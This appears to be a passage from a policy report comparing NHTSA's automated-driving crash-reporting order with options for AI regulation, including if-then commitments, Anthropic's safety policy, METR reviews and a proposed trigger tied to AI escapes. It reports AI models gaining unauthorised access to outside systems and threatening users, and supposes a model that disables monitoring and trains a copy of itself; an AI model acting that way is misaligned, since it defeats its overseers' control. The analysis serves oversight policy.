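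The agency created it with NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Driver-assistance systems can steer and control speed together, but a human must supervise them constantly. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA issued the order under its existing powers and can amend it without Congress, as it has done three times:

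| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Original, June 2021 | One day to report serious crashes; monthly reports on other crashes of automated driving systems |
| First amendment, August 2021 | A new online form, with no change to the duties |
| Second amendment, May 2023 | Five days for some less serious crashes; a revised definition of when a system counts as "engaged" |
| Third amendment, June 2025 | Five days for all serious crashes; fewer reports of minor crashes; no duplicate reports |

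In *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, Walters and Watkins (2023) attribute the second amendment partly to industry concerns. The third amendment drew more clearly on the agency's experience. Companies had needed staff on call at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, yet NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Two companies sometimes reported the same crash, which confused officials more than it helped them. After reading thousands of reports, the agency concluded that minor bumps rarely led to useful investigations.

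NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the changes, together with companies' growing experience, cut the yearly work by 39%, from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The remaining work costs about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of about 110 companies.

Politics may have influenced these changes too. In late 2024 Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the order, and the new administration was looking for rules to cut. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer covered some crashes and did little about underreporting. Evidence and politics both favoured lighter reporting requirements, so it is hard to separate their effects. But because reports on driver-assistance systems had informed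 numerous investigations, NHTSA later rejected a request to stop collecting them. This is a better sign that officials were weighing how useful the reports were.

One investigation that drew on the reports led Tesla to recall about 2 million cars in December 2023 to change its Autopilot software. NHTSA has also penalized a company for incomplete reporting. In 2023 a car struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

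### What the crash reports miss

The order still does not require companies to look for crashes, only to report those they learn of from any source. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford's cars sent it data on how the system performed, but Ford had not designed this data collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes.

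NHTSA replied to comments like this by saying that its definition already covers information from any source. This does not solve the problem, because Ford had no information to report until someone else supplied it. AI developers could be in the same position if a law required them to report incidents they know about but not to monitor their models.

The public also sees less of the data than the agency does. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential their description of a crash, the software version, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson reported that an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes in the federal records, and questioned how much the public could learn from them with so much removed.

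The reports also do not show which system is safest. A company that reports 100 crashes may have safer cars than one that reports 10 if its cars drive 50 times as far, but the order does not require companies to report total mileage. NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of defects and does not intend them for an "apples-to-apples" comparison. Not requiring mileage is a reasonable way to limit the burden on companies, but it makes the data much less useful for deciding how safe an automated car should have to be.

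Broader safety rules are now under discussion. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and develop tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The Office of Management and Budget scheduled the first formal request for comments for October 2026 and classifies the project as deregulatory, since uniform federal tests could replace differing state requirements.

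The crash order may have contributed less to this plan than it seems. The recent problems included Waymo cars that sped through construction zones and failed to stop for school buses. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that Morrison had also complained of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. A car can do all these things without hitting anything, so companies would not have to report them under the order. Police, schools and passengers can see a car ignore a school bus, but few outsiders can see what an AI model does inside a laboratory.

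Other changes would loosen the rules for carmakers. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes the plan to let driverless vehicles omit the brake pedal, and NHTSA may also drop the requirement for mirrors. These changes follow mainly from the design of the vehicles rather than from crash reports, since a car that no human can drive does not need a pedal.

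NHTSA received 14 comments on the order in spring 2026, most of which supported keeping it, and left the 2025 version unchanged. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) limits the reporting duty to three years from the date of issue, so the duty will end in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would make the duty more durable but slower to amend.

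### Why some data led to action

The regimes differ in four ways that could explain their results:

| Regime | Data quality | Analytical staff | Who could act | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | High, with independent measurements | International expert panels | The parties, by a binding vote | Falling, as substitutes appeared |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Rough company figures, but public | EPA staff, journalists and campaigners | Congress | High for industry |
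| Genetic engineering guidelines | Good on K-12, poor on later gene therapy | Scientific advisers and NIH staff | The NIH director | Low, since looser rules saved work |
| Early-warning reports | Inconsistent and sometimes incomplete | Four analysts | NHTSA | High for carmakers |
| Automated-driving crash order | Fast, but with no mileage and some missed crashes | NHTSA investigators | NHTSA | Low for changes to reporting, higher for safety standards |

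NHTSA had the power to act throughout the ignition-switch failure, so that power was clearly not enough. The toxic-release figures were influential even though they were rough, so good data were not always necessary. Anyone could read those figures, and their influence did not depend on a small office noticing a pattern. California and New York keep individual incident reports confidential, so they will depend much more on their own analysts.

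The cost of acting seems to matter a great deal. Rules were easiest to change when the change saved money or companies already had an alternative. Cost also affects what agencies collect. NHTSA, which already expects almost 9,600 reports a year, refused to require reports of near misses partly because of the burden. California's November recommendations cited only dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments, so a state could probably collect reports of near misses at a much lower total cost.

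These comparisons come from a selected sample. People still write about the ozone treaty because it worked and about the ignition switch because so many people died, but reporting systems that quietly achieved nothing attract little research. The share of successes here can't show how often reporting leads to better rules. McCray and colleagues searched more broadly for planned adaptation and found few cases, which suggests that success is uncommon.

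## Should a law fix in advance what evidence will change the rules?

NIH relaxed its rules on genetic engineering without first settling which results would justify a change. Most review clauses name a reviewer and a date but also leave open which findings would justify a change. The alternative is a preset trigger, a condition written in advance that changes a rule when evidence meets it.

Simple triggers already exist. A compute threshold imposes duties once a training run passes a certain size. Physicians check fewer renewals after the first 250 in Utah's prescribing pilot. Both triggers depend on quantities that are easy to count but only loosely related to danger. A more ambitious trigger would depend on evidence of the danger itself.

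Open-ended review can work without triggers, as it did under the Montreal Protocol, but the parties to that treaty had good measurements and increasingly cheap substitutes for the chemicals they were restricting. Legislators who expect a harder argument over whether to change the rules have more reason to settle part of it in advance.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of triggers in 2023, argued for them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Under an "if-then commitment", a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

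His main example is a model that can advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. Its developer could then release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft by terrorists, and should not even store it if it could not do so.

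Testing for the tripwire is difficult. In the ideal experiment, one group would try to build a weapon with the model's help and another with only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless substitutes or ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, requiring developers to have the safeguards in place once tests show that the capability is near.

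The main attraction of fixing the evidence in advance is political. Someone who expects a model to trigger the new rules next year and someone who expects that none ever will can support the same commitment, since the second person thinks it will require little beyond the tests. Developers also learn which safeguards to start building.

The same reasoning applies to the standard of proof. Before the evidence arrives, neither side knows whom a given standard will favour, so both have some reason to choose a fair one. Once a report points to a danger, a company facing a costly rule can always ask for another study. If the statute already states how much proof is enough, the company has to persuade legislators to change it, which is harder than persuading them to wait.

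### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Calls for more evidence have often delayed action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The paper compares his argument with recent ones against AI laws, including Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and a technology can look safe until its first disaster.

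Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for instance by requiring documents and reports. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. For process rules, they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt them, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules. SB 53 at least partly meets several of these, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

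Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

The two groups are closer than this suggests. In 2025 Bommasani and the same co-authors, joined by three others who had worked on the California Report, called for policies that produce evidence, including safety disclosures, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They too warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. Both groups want disclosure now and would want more evidence before imposing strict limits. They differ mainly over how suspicious to be of people who say the evidence is still too weak.

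That leaves open how much evidence should lead a government to go from requiring disclosure to imposing limits. Bommasani's group comes closer to an answer by recommending research on if-then protocols, which it notes are common in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. Much like Karnofsky, it reasons that people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

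### What happened to one company's triggers

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy set capability levels, required stronger safeguards at each one, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them.

The policy had some success. It led the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons and activate them in May 2025. But when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it explained that the preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial, which the company supported,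 also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher level, as Williams and Freund explain, because reaching one could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause and turned the most expensive safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

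One of Anthropic's reasons for retreating was that it would fall behind rivals that had made no such promise. A statute could address this by binding the rivals too. But it would not make the biology tests any clearer, and developers would still have a reason to avoid findings that cost them money.

Developers could avoid setting off a trigger by choosing tests that their models are likely to fail, or by not looking very hard for risks. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers already advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because companies can lose lawsuits over those documents. A trigger that penalised developers for discovering a risk would make this worse unless the law also required them to test for it. Triggers based on tests are also weaker when models suspect they are being tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern about alignment assessments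 in a review of an Anthropic risk report, according to PulseAugur.

Some risks will not match any trigger that a law sets in advance. In its February revision, Anthropic added a category for sabotage by AI models and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. That summer, one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic can change its list at any time, but a poor guess in a statute stays in force until legislators find time to correct it.

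In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments, though he could imagine the practices being mature enough to regulate in about two years. About two years have now passed, and the biology results suggest that some of the tests are still not ready.

### Triggers that remove duties

Developers may object that triggers presume stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that disclosure will lead to stricter rules only if the information persuades policymakers. That answer is good for an open-ended review but weaker for a preset trigger, because the rule can change without policymakers reconsidering it.

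Triggers can relax rules as well as tighten them. A law could release developers from a disclosure duty if the harm the duty was meant to reveal does not appear. This would give developers a reason to report well and prevent a precaution from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it.

The difficulty is that an absence of incidents can be weak evidence. Suppose that serious incidents happen at random, once every two years on average. The probability of none in three years is

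e^(−3/2) ≈ 0.22

A law that lifted the duty after three quiet years would therefore do so more than a fifth of the time even if the danger had not changed. Near misses are more common and so more informative. If there were normally four a year, the probability of a year without any would be only

e^(−4) ≈ 0.02

A trigger that releases developers from a rule should count near misses, but someone should first check that they were looking for near misses. Otherwise the developers with the worst monitoring would qualify first.

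### A threshold that Anthropic expected to meet

It can be hard to judge whether a trigger has been met. On 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires Anthropic's AI to be improving twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

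The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It makes sense to allow this because test results reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waited for them might act too late. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

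The earlier measurements were close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty and described a figure above two as plausible. METR saw the private version and calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

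METR's later study of Anthropic's progress did not settle the matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was quite unsure of this as well.

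To see how such uncertainty affects a trigger, suppose the law is meant to apply at a true speed-up of 2. Suppose also that estimates of the speed-up have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.3, slightly less than METR's interval implies.

| True speed-up | If the trigger is an estimate of 2.0 | If the trigger is an estimate of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 16% chance of a false alarm | 50% chance of a false alarm |
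| 2.3 | 16% chance of a miss | 2% chance of a miss |

Karnofsky's buffer makes misses much rarer but causes many more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the trigger sets off. A buffer makes sense if the trigger leads to an extra audit, but it would be hard to defend if the trigger stopped a company from releasing products.

The consequences Anthropic set for itself are fairly mild. It plans to keep central records of its AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, do more security research, and run more systematic tests of its models' alignment. The mild consequences may help explain why it was willing to declare the threshold met based on a forecast, when its old policy had given it a reason to hold back. One case can't prove this, but it suggests that a law should not attach its heaviest penalty to the first finding.

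### Who should judge, and on what evidence?

The public could not check Anthropic's decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason, since publishing the methods behind a dangerous speed-up could spread it. But the withheld material included forecasts for future models, which matter most when a company bases its decision on expectations.

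The developer knows the most, but it should not be the only one to decide whether a trigger has been met when that decision could cost it money. Its analysis may also be poor. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

An outside evaluator can do better if it has enough access. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. But they were there with the company's permission, and the company decided how much of the evidence they could publish. An evaluator appointed by law would need a legal right to the evidence, including forecasts and failed tests.

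The best arrangement is probably for a public agency to decide after independent scientists have examined the unredacted evidence and given written advice. The agency could keep trade secrets confidential but would have to publish its reasons. METR's agreement with Anthropic has a useful rule that always let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

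A law could also accept a developer's own declaration as sufficient evidence that it has crossed a threshold. A company that has told investors it crossed the threshold would find it hard to deny this to a regulator. Lawyers might advise companies to stop making such declarations, so this would work only alongside a duty to assess regularly whether the threshold has been crossed.

### A model trigger

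Legislators could start with escapes from test environments, which are easier to define than a speed-up in research. The following trigger could form part of a state disclosure law:

| Part | Provision |
|---|---|
| Measure | Within 12 months, frontier models from at least two developers gain access to outside computer systems without the owners' permission, whether or not anyone suffers harm |
| Judge | The agency that receives incident reports, with written advice from three independent scientists who see the full evidence |
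| Deadline | 60 days after the second report, with published reasons |
| Consequence | For two years, large developers must have an outside team test their containment before they use a new frontier model internally |
| Default outcome | If the agency misses the deadline, the testing duty applies for six months |
| Appeal | A developer can go to court within 30 days, but the duty applies in the meantime unless the court suspends it |

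The measure requires escapes at two developers because a failure at one may call only for enforcement. The testing duty ends after two years unless new escapes meet the measure again, so the trigger can remove a duty as well as impose one. An agency can usually keep a rule unchanged by doing nothing, but under the default the rule changes unless the agency acts.

Such a trigger also eases the legal problem with delegation, because the legislature chooses the new rule and the agency decides only whether the condition has been met. American courts have long accepted this. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the President to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from any country he found to be charging unreasonable duties on American products.

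The OpenAI and Anthropic escapes of summer 2026 would probably have met the measure. If the second report had arrived at the end of August, the agency would have had to decide by the end of October, about three weeks before California published recommendations that are still not law. But anyone drafting a trigger now already knows about those escapes, so this is not a fair test.

A false alarm is a better test of a fixed measure. Suppose a coding agent finds an old password in a file and uses it to log in to a former supplier's server. The agent reads nothing important, and the supplier hardly minds. Six months later, a second developer reports a similar event. Both events meet the measure, although careless handling of passwords caused them and better containment tests would do little to prevent them.

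If the agency may decide only whether the measure has been met, every large developer must now pay for tests. Six developers running two tests each at $500,000 a test would spend $6 million, which is wasteful but tolerable for companies of this size. If the agency may also decide whether the events were serious, it can avoid the waste, but it can also find reasons not to act after a real escape. A compromise would let the agency set the trigger aside only if at least two of the three scientists agree and it publishes their advice.

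Suppose a model switches off part of its developer's monitoring and spends a month using the company's chips to train a copy of itself, without ever leaving the company's network. This could be more dangerous than either of the summer's escapes, but the trigger would not apply because no outside system is involved. Expanding the measure to include every unauthorised action inside a company would cover this case, but it would also cover thousands of trivial errors.

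Legislators could add this case to the measure, but they would not think of every other one. The law would still need an open-ended review, in which the agency must report serious events that fell outside the trigger and recommend whether to change the trigger. This review depends on developers noticing what their models did, so the law should also require them to monitor their models and keep records.
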